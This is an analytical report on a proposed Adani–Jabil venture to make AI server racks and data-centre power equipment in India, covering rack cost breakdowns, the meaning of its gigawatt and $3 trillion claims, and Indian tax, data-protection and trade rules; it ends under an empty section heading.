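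No factory in India makes advanced AI processors or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a rack factory would not change that. Making them requires chip plants, which cost many times more than an assembly line and take years to reach good quality.

NVIDIA does not publish a cost breakdown for the rack, but prices from the previous generation, Blackwell, allow a rough estimate. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2024 that each Blackwell processor would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and analysts at the time put the price of a 72-GPU rack at around $3 million. The GPUs would therefore come to between $2.16 million and $2.88 million, or 72% to 96% of the total. The true share was probably nearer 72%, because 96% leaves too little for the rest of the rack. The GPU price includes the HBM, which is inside the GPU package.

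The remaining quarter or so of the price covers ordinary memory and storage, along with the CPUs, switch chips and network cards, many of which also come from NVIDIA. It also covers what Adani and Jabil propose to supply, such as the cabinet, the power and cooling parts, and the labour of assembly and testing. Their contribution might be around a tenth of the price, though this is a rough estimate and the share will vary between racks. Transformers, switchgear and other equipment for the building are priced separately, and the venture could make a much larger part of their value itself.

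The venture could still buy the chips and sell complete racks. Its revenue would then look large, but most of the money would go to NVIDIA and the memory makers. A customer could instead buy the processors and send them to the factory for assembly, an arrangement called consignment. The venture would then need less cash and record much less revenue for the same work.

Supply is as important as cost. Dastoor told analysts that demand for HBM and the most complex circuit boards was high and that waiting times had grown longer. He said hyperscalers and Jabil's other large customers "get more than their fair share" of some scarce parts. Jabil benefits from this when it builds for them, but the advantage belongs to the customers, and a new Indian company would not gain it by signing a contract with Adani.

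The claim that the venture would be a single source is most believable for power and cooling equipment. A colocation provider might well buy transformers, switchgear and coolant distribution units from the venture, have the venture's engineers install them, and call one company when something goes wrong. But Adani and Jabil have not listed backup generators or uninterruptible power supplies, although their lists are only examples. Jabil said in 2025 that it was expanding into uninterruptible power supplies.

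For racks, "single-source" can only mean that the customer deals with one supplier, because the venture would depend on a handful of foreign companies for the parts that do the computing. Some buyers may not want a single supplier. Hyperscalers usually split their orders among several manufacturers so that problems at one factory do not stop a project, and an Indian plant could be one of those suppliers.

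The venture's dependence on chips will hurt it more with some customers than with others. A hyperscaler with its own supply could send processors to India for assembly, if export rules at the time allowed it. A bank or smaller cloud company ordering a complete rack would have to wait for the venture to obtain the processors, and Adani and Jabil have not announced a supply agreement.

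## What multi-gigawatt and $3 trillion mean

The two biggest numbers in the Adani–Jabil plan, "multi-gigawatt" and $3 trillion, both depend heavily on what they include, because bought-in chips make up most of a rack's price. The $3 trillion could cover whole AI data centres or only the equipment that the factories would make themselves, which is at most a fifth of the cost.

### From gigawatts to racks

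A rack factory's capacity is stated as the power its racks will draw, but the factory itself uses far less, much of it for testing. If it makes 1 GW of racks a year and tests each one at full load for a day, the tests use on average 1/365 of 1 GW, or 2.7 MW, plus the power for cooling. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to Quartz (2026). The research group Epoch AI expected only five data centres of that size or larger to come online in 2026.

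To turn gigawatts into racks, divide the power by what each rack needs:

racks = 1,000,000 kW × GW ÷ (kW per rack × overhead ratio)

The overhead ratio, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. It is above 1 because pumps, chillers and lights also use electricity and transformers lose some as heat. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for a large AI site, based on work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A site in a hot climate would probably have a higher ratio.

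A gigawatt can power about 7,700 racks at 130 kW each, roughly the draw of NVIDIA's previous Blackwell generation, if all the power goes to the racks. If the whole facility uses 1.25 times as much power as its racks, the number falls to about 6,150. The American research firm Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kW, according to 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Ming-Chi Kuo's range is 190 to 230 kW.

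| Power per rack | Racks per GW, no overhead | At a ratio of 1.14 | At a ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 kW (illustrative) | 7,700 | 6,750 | 6,150 |
| 190 kW (Kuo, lower setting) | 5,250 | 4,600 | 4,200 |
| 220 kW (Bernstein) | 4,550 | 4,000 | 3,650 |
| 230 kW (Kuo, higher setting) | 4,350 | 3,800 | 3,500 |

Bernstein's estimate of how many Rubin racks a gigawatt would power is 3,557, lower than any figure in the Rubin row. It assumes a PUE of 1.15 and that a tenth of the electricity for computing goes to equipment outside the AI racks. The racks therefore get 78% of the site's power, an effective overhead ratio of about 1.28.

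The table also implies that a factory's capacity in gigawatts can rise without any expansion. A plant that makes 7,700 racks a year has a capacity of 1 GW if each rack draws 130 kW, and 1.7 GW if each draws 220 kW. Making the higher-power racks would take more electricity for testing, but not many more workers or much more floor space. If racks keep drawing more power, "multi-gigawatt" will become an easier target each year.

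### Three ways to read "multi-gigawatt"

The most important ambiguity is whether "multi-gigawatt" means output per year or in total, which the companies had not made clear by October. Evertiq wrote that month that the rack capacity would support computing systems "with a combined power capacity of several gigawatts". "Combined" could equally mean a running total or one year's racks added together.

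Bernstein expects the AI equipment shipped worldwide to need 35.5 GW of data centre power in 2026 and 43.3 GW in 2027, up from 27 GW in 2025. A plant making 2 GW a year, the least that "multi-gigawatt" can mean, would supply nearly 5% of the 2027 total, which would make it a significant supplier by world standards. If it made 2 GW over five years instead, it would supply less than 1% and be a useful regional factory.

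The implied revenue is another reason to doubt the annual reading, at least for the early years. At Bernstein's price of $7.52 million a rack, 2 GW of complete Rubin racks would sell for $53 billion to $68 billion, depending on the overhead. Jabil expects $44.5 billion in revenue from its entire business in fiscal 2027. Unless customers supplied the chips, the venture would be larger than either partner has implied to investors.

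A gigawatt could also refer to the power used by the computers alone or by the whole site. Epoch AI distinguishes four nested levels of power use in an AI data centre: the GPUs alone, the servers that contain them, all the computing equipment, and the full facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Operators may quote any of the last three. The computer load is the natural measure for a factory, and Evertiq's phrase "computing systems" suggests that meaning. By that measure, a gigawatt is about 4,550 Rubin racks, 28% more than Bernstein's figure of 3,557 for a gigawatt of site power.

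Finally, the gigawatts might cover racks alone or the power equipment too. Adani and Jabil attached "multi-GW" only to racks, in both June and October. Counting only racks is sensible, because adding the power equipment would inflate the figure. Each of the two sets of transformers between the grid and the computers has to carry roughly the full load, so a single data centre with 1 GW of racks could need more than 2.5 GW of transformers, even before the operator adds spares.

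### What a gigawatt costs

Bernstein estimated in October that a data centre full of Vera Rubin racks, with a total site power of 1 GW, would cost $39.5 billion. The table below multiplies its estimates for one rack by 3,557 and adds its figures for the rest of the site.

| Item | Cost per GW, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory | 16.6 | 42% |
| Other memory and storage | 3.9 | 10% |
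| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| CPUs, cabinet, assembly, and power and cooling inside the rack | 2.1 | 5% |
| Power equipment for the site | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling equipment for the site | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

The first four lines cover the racks, which cost $26.8 billion in total. GPUs and their memory make up 62% of that, compared with at least 72% at Blackwell prices. The share is lower mainly because other memory and networking now cost so much.

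Other estimates are similar. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, puts the cost of a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion, with two-thirds going to computing equipment. Epoch AI's typical figure is $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but this is per gigawatt of server power. Bernstein's $39.5 billion would be about $50 billion on the same basis. Epoch AI's newer cost model, which uses the cheaper Blackwell racks, comes to nearly $38 billion for a gigawatt of computing load, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in November. Computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost or a little more in all of these estimates.

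These figures date quickly. A year ago Bernstein estimated $35 billion a gigawatt for Blackwell, while NVIDIA was citing $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). In June 2026 Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion a gigawatt and $9.1 million a rack for Rubin, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026). Four months later its analysts cut the rack estimate by 17%, after lowering their assumed price for high-bandwidth memory from $48 to $30.60 a gigabyte and their estimate of the storage in each rack from 2.2 petabytes to about 0.6.

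Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer, based in Taiwan, also cited the $47 billion figure. 董 reported in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* that Liu said a gigawatt needed 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Those numbers exactly match Bernstein's from June, so Liu was almost certainly repeating them, and his figures should not count as independent support.

### How much a contract manufacturer could sell

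If the venture bought the chips and sold both complete racks and the site's power and cooling equipment, it could in principle invoice $31.8 billion of the $39.5 billion.

The narrower measure counts only what the factories would make. Excluding processors, memory, storage and networking, the racks contain about $1.4 billion of work per gigawatt, made up of the cabinet, internal power and cooling, simpler boards, and assembly. If the venture also built some of the network switches and cables, its share might reach a tenth of the racks' price, or $2.7 billion. Power and cooling equipment for the site adds $5 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion to $7.7 billion per gigawatt, or 16% to 20% of the data centre's cost.

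This range is rough because the $5 billion includes backup generators, which Adani and Jabil have not listed, and excludes $3.2 billion of other mechanical and electrical equipment, some of which the venture might win. In *Beyond compute* (2025), the consulting firm McKinsey puts power and cooling equipment at 47% to 58% of spending on everything except computers. That share of the $12.7 billion that Bernstein allows for the site is $6.0 billion to $7.4 billion, more than the $5 billion used here.

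The venture's revenue from a gigawatt of racks might be $1.4 billion under consignment, compared with $26.8 billion if it bought the chips itself. A sales target would therefore mean little until the partners said which arrangement they planned to use.

### The $3 trillion beside other forecasts

The companies have not said what their $3 trillion figure includes. In a release filed in June, Adani Enterprises called it only a "global market opportunity". In October, IANS described it as the companies' own estimate and still gave the period as seven years, although four months had passed.

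Spread evenly over seven years, $3 trillion is $429 billion a year. The forecasts below cover different things over different periods, but most are much larger.

| Source | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adani and Jabil | Over $3 trillion | Seven years, about 2026 to 2033 | Not stated |
| Bank of America | $1 trillion, then $2.1 trillion, then $2.93 trillion | 2026, 2028 and 2030, each a single year | Data centre spending worldwide |
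| Van Nieuwerburgh | $10.3 trillion | 2025 to 2032 | AI data centres in the United States, with their computers and power infrastructure |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Over $800 billion | 2026 | All capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |
| BloombergNEF | Nearly $750 billion | 2026 | Capital spending by the 14 largest listed data centre operators |
| US Census Bureau | $85 billion | Annual pace reported in October 2026 | US data centre buildings, without servers or racks |

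ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026) reports Bank of America's forecast. The bank's analysts appear to include computers in the total, since Открытые системы's *BofA* (2026) lists chip makers and server developers among the main beneficiaries. If spending grows steadily between the years they give figures for, the world would spend about $10 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Even counting only from mid-2026, spending would pass $3 trillion by mid-2028, while Adani and Jabil allow seven years for it to reach that amount.

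The two estimates of operators' spending look inconsistent, because 14 companies should spend more than five. The difference is probably due to timing, since Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, used construction data from September 2025, and forecasts of AI spending rose during 2026. Both totals also include spending on things that a rack factory could not supply. For instance, Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses.

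The Census figure shows how much a total can depend on what it counts. Spending on American data centre construction rose 73% in a year, according to Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, but was still only about a tenth of the five hyperscalers' capital spending.

### What the figure might be counting

The $3 trillion implies spending of $429 billion a year. If that covers whole data centres, at $39.5 billion per gigawatt, the world would add only 11 GW a year. Bernstein thinks the industry is shipping equipment for three times that capacity in 2026, so the $3 trillion figure would be far too low on this reading.

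If the $3 trillion figure covers complete racks, it corresponds to 16 GW a year. That is close to a forecast Liu cited in June, in which the world's computing load grows from 68 GW in 2024 to 174 GW in 2030, or almost 18 GW a year. Racks for 18 GW a year would cost $3.4 trillion over seven years, which fits "exceeding $3 trillion" fairly well. But Adani and Jabil also list transformers and cooling plant among their products, and the forecast includes ordinary computers, which cost much less than AI racks.

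If the $3 trillion covers only the kinds of equipment the venture's factories would make, at $6.4 billion to $7.7 billion a gigawatt, the world would need to add an average of 56 to 67 GW a year for seven years. That average is 30% to 55% more than Bernstein expects the industry to ship in 2027, which is ambitious but possible if the boom lasts.

The companies may have meant any of these, but the middle one needs the fewest assumptions. They may instead have taken a round number from a consultant's forecast.

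### The case that it is too low

The five hyperscalers are already spending nearly twice the yearly average that $3 trillion implies. If their spending fell immediately to its 2025 level of a little over $400 billion and stayed there for seven years, they alone would still spend about $2.8 trillion. So $3 trillion would be a reasonable estimate of all AI data centre spending only if there were something like an immediate and lasting slump.

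Capacity forecasts support the same conclusion. Bank of America Institute expects the world to have more than 200 GW of data centres by 2030, up from Liu's figure of 68 GW for 2024. That is growth of at least 22 GW a year. Building all of it for AI at Bernstein's price would cost around $6 trillion over seven years. Some of it will be cheaper, ordinary capacity, but the total would still reach $3 trillion even if half of it cost nothing.

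Owners will also have to replace the equipment they have bought. According to Bernstein, Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, so most equipment installed in 2025 and 2026 will reach the end of its accounting life within Adani and Jabil's seven-year period. Replacing those two years' shipments, which total 62.5 GW, would cost about $1.7 trillion at current Rubin prices. Some owners will run old machines for longer, but new chips do much more work with the same electricity, so owners have a strong reason to upgrade when power is scarce.

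According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Spending has grown more slowly because each generation of chips does more per dollar, but investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking still doubled to 1.4% of American GDP by the first quarter of 2026.

### The case that it is too high

The objections apply more strongly to the forecasts than to the $3 trillion, though they would eventually apply to that too. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion would require spending an average of 3.6% of American GDP for eight years, about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure for early 2026. He writes that this would exceed the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms relative to the economy. There is no precedent for investors paying for so much, though that does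 not prove it cannot happen.

Funding is also getting harder to find. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. More of the buildout now depends on leases, private credit and joint ventures, whose investors can lose heavily if a single tenant leaves or the equipment becomes obsolete. If lenders pulled back, the owners of a factory due to open in 2028 would be looking for their first customers in a shrinking market.

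Buildings and power connections are another limit. Bernstein expects the United States to add about 18 GW of data centre capacity in 2026, while the industry ships equipment for 35.5 GW worldwide. Bernstein attributes the gap to the delay between delivery and use and to construction outside the United States. Both explanations are plausible, but if much of the gap were equipment waiting for buildings and power, buyers would eventually order less.

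Falling prices could shrink the market's dollar value even if no one cancels an order. In October, Bernstein cut its estimate for Rubin capacity by $7.8 billion per gigawatt. It expects 12.1 GW of Rubin equipment to ship in 2027, so the revision lowered projected spending for that year by about $94 billion. Cheaper memory would sharply reduce any market estimate that includes memory but would barely affect a contract manufacturer's profit.

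### What a 1% share would be worth

A total market is everything that buyers spend. An addressable market is the part that a company could supply, given its products and where it can sell them. Expected sales are what the company will probably win, which depends on its factory, rivals and customers' plans. Broadcom and AMD, for example, have put their addressable market in data centres at about $15 billion to $20 billion a gigawatt, roughly half of Bernstein's estimate of the total cost at the time. Adani and Jabil have published only one figure for the market and no sales forecast.

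One per cent of $3 trillion is $30 billion, or about $4.3 billion a year over seven years. That would be about 12% of Jabil's fiscal 2026 revenue. At Jabil's profit margin that year, just under 3%, those sales would earn about $125 million a year in profit for the two partners to share.

If the $3 trillion is instead the cost of whole data centres, and the venture can sell only the 16% to 20% it would make itself, its addressable market is $490 billion to $590 billion. A 1% share would be worth $700 million to $840 million a year, still less than the $1 billion that Dastoor treated as material in June. McKinsey estimates the opportunity in powering and cooling data centres at $800 billion, and 1% of that would be worth $8 billion in total.

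According to Arnold, about three-quarters of the capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, where Jabil already has factories making the same equipment. If the Indian venture sold only to the rest of the world, its market would be smaller still, and 1% of it would bring in around $200 million a year.

A 1% share would fall well short of the capacity target. One per cent of the equipment that Bernstein expects the industry to ship in 2027 is 0.43 GW, and the venture would need nearly five times that share to keep even a 2 GW-a-year factory busy. India's entire data centre capacity is forecast to reach only 5 to 8 GW by 2030.

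## The case for making AI hardware in India

In June, the companies made four claims in favour of building in India: that Indian demand will be large, that data protection rules favour local hardware, that the tax holiday helps Indian factories compete abroad, and that India can become a major exporter. The demand forecast is reasonable, but the data protection rules and the tax holiday have little to do with where anyone makes equipment. The budget that contained the tax holiday also included tax measures that would help a factory more, which the companies did not mention.

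### How much India will need

The companies attributed their forecast of 5 to 8 GW by 2030 to the industry without naming a forecaster. The lower part of the range matches figures from the government's Press Information Bureau. Its explainer *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) put India's capacity at about 1,280 MW in February and cited industry estimates that this would grow four to five times by 2030, which gives 5.1 to 6.4 GW. In 2025, the investment bank Jefferies forecast 8 GW and the property firm Colliers a little over 4.5 GW, so the companies' range looks like a blend of several forecasts that leaves out the lowest.

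Investment plans give some support to the lower end. The Press Information Bureau counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. At Bernstein's price of $39.5 billion per gigawatt, $160 billion would pay for about 4 GW of Vera Rubin capacity and bring India's total to 5.3 GW. Ordinary data centres cost much less, so the money could build more capacity, but companies do not build everything they announce.

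The largest hyperscaler pledges date from late 2025. All three are plans for spending over several years.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | An AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with Adani's data centre business and the telecoms company Airtel as partners |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training and operations |
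| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion | To 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including retail and logistics |

Microsoft and Amazon made their pledges, which total $52.5 billion, within about a day of each other. Adani and Jabil may have based their figure of more than $50 billion for "data center, cloud, and AI ecosystems" on these pledges. If so, they overstated the amount for data centres, because Amazon's pledge also covers warehouses and deliveries.

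Even if the forecast is right, Indian demand alone could not use the full capacity of a very large rack factory. India would add an average of 0.8 to 1.4 GW a year to grow from 1.28 GW in February 2026 to between 5 and 8 GW at the end of 2030. A factory making 2 GW of racks a year would have to export between 30% and 60% of its output even if it won every order in India. A factory making 2 GW over several years could rely on Indian orders, but it would still need a large share of them.

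Winning that share would be hard, because data centre operators in India do not have to buy Indian equipment. Hyperscalers generally use the same hardware designs around the world and buy the hardware from a short list of approved manufacturers. The venture would have a better chance with power and cooling equipment, where local service matters more. If all the capacity India is expected to add by 2030 were for AI, its power and cooling equipment would cost $19 billion to $34 billion at Bernstein's prices.

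### What the data protection law covers

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates how organisations collect, use and protect people's data. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it applies only to digital personal data. The Act has no rule about where a company's servers come from.

The Act does not require most data to stay in India. Section 16, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Section 16. Processing of personal data outside India*, lets the government restrict transfers to countries that it names. The accompanying rules also let personal data leave India unless the government imposes conditions or restrictions, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench.

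The strictest provision is rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government designates for reasons such as the amount of sensitive data they handle. From May 2027, they must store in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with records of how that data moves. A social network or a large bank might need more computers in India as a result, but it could comply using servers built in Taiwan.

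Another rule requires organisations to keep certain data and logs for at least a year, which should increase demand for storage. The security rule covers encryption, access controls, monitoring and backups, and both rules apply regardless of where the equipment was made.

The companies' argument is therefore indirect. Data rules may bring more data centres to India, and a factory in India would be close to them. Some older rules have the same effect. Since 2018, for instance, the central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data in India.

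Adani and Jabil could have made a stronger argument from India's purchasing and import rules. Government buyers give preference to products with at least 50% local content, and they generally exclude suppliers below 20% from tenders that are not global. Transformers and switchgear could meet the 50% threshold, but an AI rack would probably fall short of 20% because the venture's own contribution might be a tenth of the price. A rack might still qualify if officials used a more generous formula, as they have for some electronics.

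In November 2023, India also began requiring importers of laptops and servers to get authorisation. Officials used the system mainly to monitor imports, but the government could tighten it to favour local factories.

### Who gets the tax holiday

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced the tax holiday on 1 February 2026. From April 2026 to March 2047, it exempts foreign companies from Indian tax on income from cloud services they provide through Indian data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had worried that using data centres in India would create a taxable presence there, according to Business Today (2026). India might then have taxed part of the profit they made from customers elsewhere.

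On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Tax's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026) described the beneficiaries of the tax break as foreign companies "operating data centers in India". The law that followed is narrower. The foreign company may not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure, according to the accounting firm PwC. An Indian company must run the centre, and the foreign company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

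Both of those Indian companies pay normal tax. If the data centre operator belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the tax authorities will accept a declared profit of 15% of its costs without a detailed check. At India's common corporate tax rate of about 25%, an operator with costs of $1 billion a year would pay about $38 million a year in tax on that profit.

Opposition politicians raised concerns about these tax breaks for foreign companies, and Sitharaman replied that they came with "structural conditionalities", according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). Parliament loosened some of the conditions five months later. The foreign company and the data centre no longer need individual government notification, and the Indian operator may lease the centre instead of owning it, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment)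 Bill, 2026*.

None of this gives an equipment manufacturer a tax exemption. A cloud company gets the same relief whether its racks come from Gujarat or Taiwan. Any racks the venture exported would go to data centres outside India, where the holiday does not apply. The venture would pay ordinary company tax. India offered new manufacturers a 15% rate, but only if they began production by March 2024.

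The best argument for the companies' claim about exports is scale. If the tax holiday brings more data centres to India, a local factory could sell more at home, spread its fixed costs over more units and offer foreign buyers a lower price. This could happen, but the saving on an AI rack would be small because most of the price goes to chip and memory makers.

The ownership condition might also help the venture by giving it a customer in India. It bars the foreign cloud company from owning "any resources" of the data centre. If that includes the computers, an Indian company would have to buy the racks as well as the building, although the cloud company would probably still choose the design and the manufacturer.

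### The tax breaks for contract manufacturers

A contract manufacturer often uses machines that belong to its customer. Under India's earlier rules, a foreign company that supplied such machines risked owing Indian tax. Apple and other companies lobbied for a change, according to NDTV. The 2026 budget exempted income from supplying the equipment until the 2030–31 tax year, and a second law, which received presidential assent on 17 August, extended the exemption to 2040–41.

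The foreign company must keep ownership of the machines, while the Indian manufacturer controls them and makes "specified electronic goods" on the foreign company's behalf. The manufacturer must also work in a customs-bonded area, where it can import parts without paying duty upfront. Duty on the parts is generally due only if the finished product is sold in India.

Rao, in *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*, lists the qualifying goods as phones, laptops, all-in-one computers, tablets, servers, very small desktop computers, wearable devices and certain parts and accessories. The full definition in TaxGuru's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposes Key Changes* does not name network switches, storage systems, transformers or cooling units. Some of these might qualify as "sub-assemblies" when installed inside a server. Servers make up most of an AI rack's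 value, but the tax authorities would have to decide whether the whole rack qualifies.

The exemption would suit the venture best if it built servers for a hyperscaler that lent it the test equipment. It would not apply if the venture sold its own racks to an Indian bank, because the venture would not be manufacturing for a foreign company.

The other important measure reduces tax for foreign suppliers that store components in bonded warehouses. The budget proposed that they could declare a profit of 2% of the components' invoice value, making the tax about 0.7% of that value. The August law instead exempted the income completely from 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2041, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*.

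On Bernstein's figures, the GPUs, memory, storage and networking for a gigawatt of Rubin racks cost $24.7 billion, so a 0.7% tax could have come to about $170 million. The venture's own work on those racks might be worth $1.4 billion. At the 6.1% margin that Jabil's AI segment reported in June, the venture would earn $85 million, half as much as the tax.

This is the most the exemption could save, because a supplier that shipped parts from abroad to order would often owe no Indian tax anyway. In practice, the exemption lets suppliers keep expensive parts beside the factory without creating a tax bill.

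The government also raised the budget of its subsidy scheme for electronic components from about ₹22,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore, roughly $4 billion. (A crore is ten million.) The scheme had drawn 149 applications, according to the Press Information Bureau. It would mainly help the companies that supply the venture with parts such as circuit boards, and those suppliers will take time to build factories.

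### Duties and subsidies

India charges no basic customs duty on imported servers. In the 1990s it joined the Information Technology Agreement, under which members of the World Trade Organization removed tariffs on computers and many of their parts. Most processors and memory chips also enter duty-free. An Indian rack factory can therefore import its most expensive parts without paying duty, but its foreign competitors can also sell finished servers in India duty-free.

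Import duties helped India's phone industry grow, but AI servers have no such protection. The government put a 20% duty on imported phones in 2017 and 2018, and cut it to 15% in 2024. The duty gave Apple and others a strong reason to assemble phones in India for Indian buyers, and exports grew from that base.

India charges import duty on some of the venture's other products. In 2025 the duty was 10% on Ethernet switches and commonly 7.5% or 10% on transformers and switchgear, although India's trade agreements lower or remove duties for some countries. These duties would help the venture sell power equipment in India but not abroad.

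India also subsidises server production. A ₹17,000 crore programme approved in 2023 pays selected manufacturers a percentage of their additional sales of laptops, tablets, servers and similar computers. Applications closed that year, so a company formed now would need a new application round to join.

A subsidy based on sales could be worth a lot to a rack maker, because the price of a rack includes its chips. At Bernstein's price of $7.52 million, a 1% subsidy would be worth $75,000 a rack, about a fifth of the value of the work the venture would do on it. The government would have reason to object, since it would be paying subsidies on the price of imported GPUs. A limit on each company's total, or a subsidy based on value added in India, would avoid this but make the scheme worth much less to the venture.

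### Selling to the United States

The United States is the largest market for AI racks, and its tariffs have changed repeatedly. In 2025 they reached 50% on many Indian goods, but Washington exempted servers, other computers and semiconductors from most of the increase. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of those tariffs in February 2026. President Trump replaced them with a temporary worldwide tariff, which the law limits to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

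Separate American tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper also cover many products made from them, which makes transformers and other electrical equipment more expensive to import. In January 2026 the administration also put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, but exempted chips going to American data centres.

Servers made in India benefited from these exemptions, but the administration could withdraw them in far less time than it takes to build a factory. A 1% tariff on a complete Rubin rack would cost $75,000. A company deciding in 2027 whether to build in India for American customers would have to guess the tariff rate for 2028 and later.

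The venture would also depend on American rules for exporting AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Under the rules that remained, Indian buyers without a Chinese parent company generally did not need a licence for NVIDIA's GPUs. The American and Indian governments said in February 2026 that they would increase trade in GPUs and other data centre goods.

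American controls still apply after the chips reach India. If the venture put NVIDIA processors into a rack and sold the rack to a third country, it would need to follow the American rules for that destination. Sales to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, could require a licence.

### India compared with other places

Low wages, the traditional reason to assemble electronics in India, make little difference to the price of an AI rack. If a rack takes 500 hours to assemble and test, and an hour of labour costs $40 in the United States and $3 in India, building it in India would save $18,500, or 0.25% of Bernstein's price. The saving would matter more to the manufacturer, because it is nearly 5% of the roughly $394,000 of work that the manufacturer does on each rack.

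Transport could use up much of that. Flying a 1.8-tonne rack to the United States at $5 a kilogram would cost $9,000, before special packing and insurance. Sea freight would be cheaper, but four extra weeks in transit would add $46,000 in interest on $7.52 million at 8% a year. The customer would also lose four weeks' use of scarce processors, which might cost it more than the interest.

Electricity prices matter even less. Running a 230 kW rack at full load for a day uses 5,520 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $550 at ten cents each. Reliability matters more, because a power cut during a test could force technicians to repeat it. India has greatly reduced its national power shortages, but local power cuts are still common enough that factories usually install backup power. A rack factory would need enough to run all the racks being tested and their cooling.

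| Location | Main attractions for a rack maker | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| India | Low wages, many engineers, growing local demand, new tax relief | Few suppliers of specialised parts, long distance to American customers, local power interruptions |
| Mexico | Delivery to the United States by lorry, large existing server industry, North American trade agreement | Uncertainty over American trade policy, power and water shortages in some industrial areas |
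| Taiwan | Chip plants, rack designers and specialist suppliers close together | Tight labour and electricity supply, risk of conflict with China |
| Malaysia | Experienced chip packaging and testing industry, many new data centres | Smaller workforce than India's, American concern about chips being diverted to China |
| United States | Closest to the largest customers, no import tariff on finished racks | High wages, shortage of skilled workers, waits for grid connections |

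Taiwan's advantage, having suppliers close by, is the hardest for India to copy. When a cooling connector leaks or a circuit board design changes, engineers in Taiwan can often visit the supplier the same day. An Indian factory might have to wait for a replacement from East Asia while millions of dollars of equipment sat unfinished. The larger components scheme could narrow the gap, but probably not by 2028.

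A hyperscaler that depends on Taiwan and Mexico could lose much of its supply to a war or a trade dispute, so it might still pay slightly more to have another source in India. This is probably the best argument for exporting AI racks from India, and it would justify a moderate share of a large customer's orders.

The export case for power equipment is different because labour and materials make up more of a transformer's price, and American buyers have sometimes waited two years or more for large units. They may accept a long sea voyage if an Indian factory can deliver sooner. However, India imports much of the special steel used in transformer cores, so a new factory would face some of the same shortages as its competitors.

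### What Jabil's Indian business shows

Jabil already has a factory at Ranjangaon, near Pune in western India, and its recent growth in the country is better evidence than any of the forecasts. The company's networking and communications revenue rose by more than 50% in the quarter before the June call, and its finance chief, Gregory Hebard, said "a strong networking ramp in India" had contributed, according to LSEG. Dastoor expected networking demand in fiscal 2027 to be similar or better.

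This growth shows that Jabil can find and train workers in India and quickly increase production of complicated equipment. Much of the output is probably exported, since Dastoor linked the demand to InfiniBand and Ethernet, the two main technologies for connecting AI servers, and India still has few large AI data centres. Jabil did not say on the call where the equipment went or how much revenue India brought in, so the near-doubling of its Indian revenue in a year could be from a small base.

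Jabil also expanded without the venture, and Indian tax relief does not seem to have been the main reason. The doubling happened over the year to June 2026, so most of it came before the new exemptions took effect in April, and network switches are not on the August list. Jabil apparently already found India attractive enough for this work.

Jabil's choices of location for other AI equipment are less encouraging. It serves its second hyperscale customer from Mexico and put its new AI data centre equipment plant in North Carolina, although it had years of experience in India. Customers may have asked for those locations, or Jabil may have wanted to be near its customers. An Indian rack factory would need at least one large customer to choose supply from India instead.

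## What each partner brings and who would pay

Adani has land, ports, power stations and a growing data centre business that could be the venture's first customer. Jabil has manufacturing experience and already sells to hyperscalers. Neither has said what the factories would cost or how the partners would pay for them. Insider Monkey's *Jabil (JBL) Guides to 24% Growth*, published a week after the October memorandum, gave no investment figure.

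### From power station to equipment

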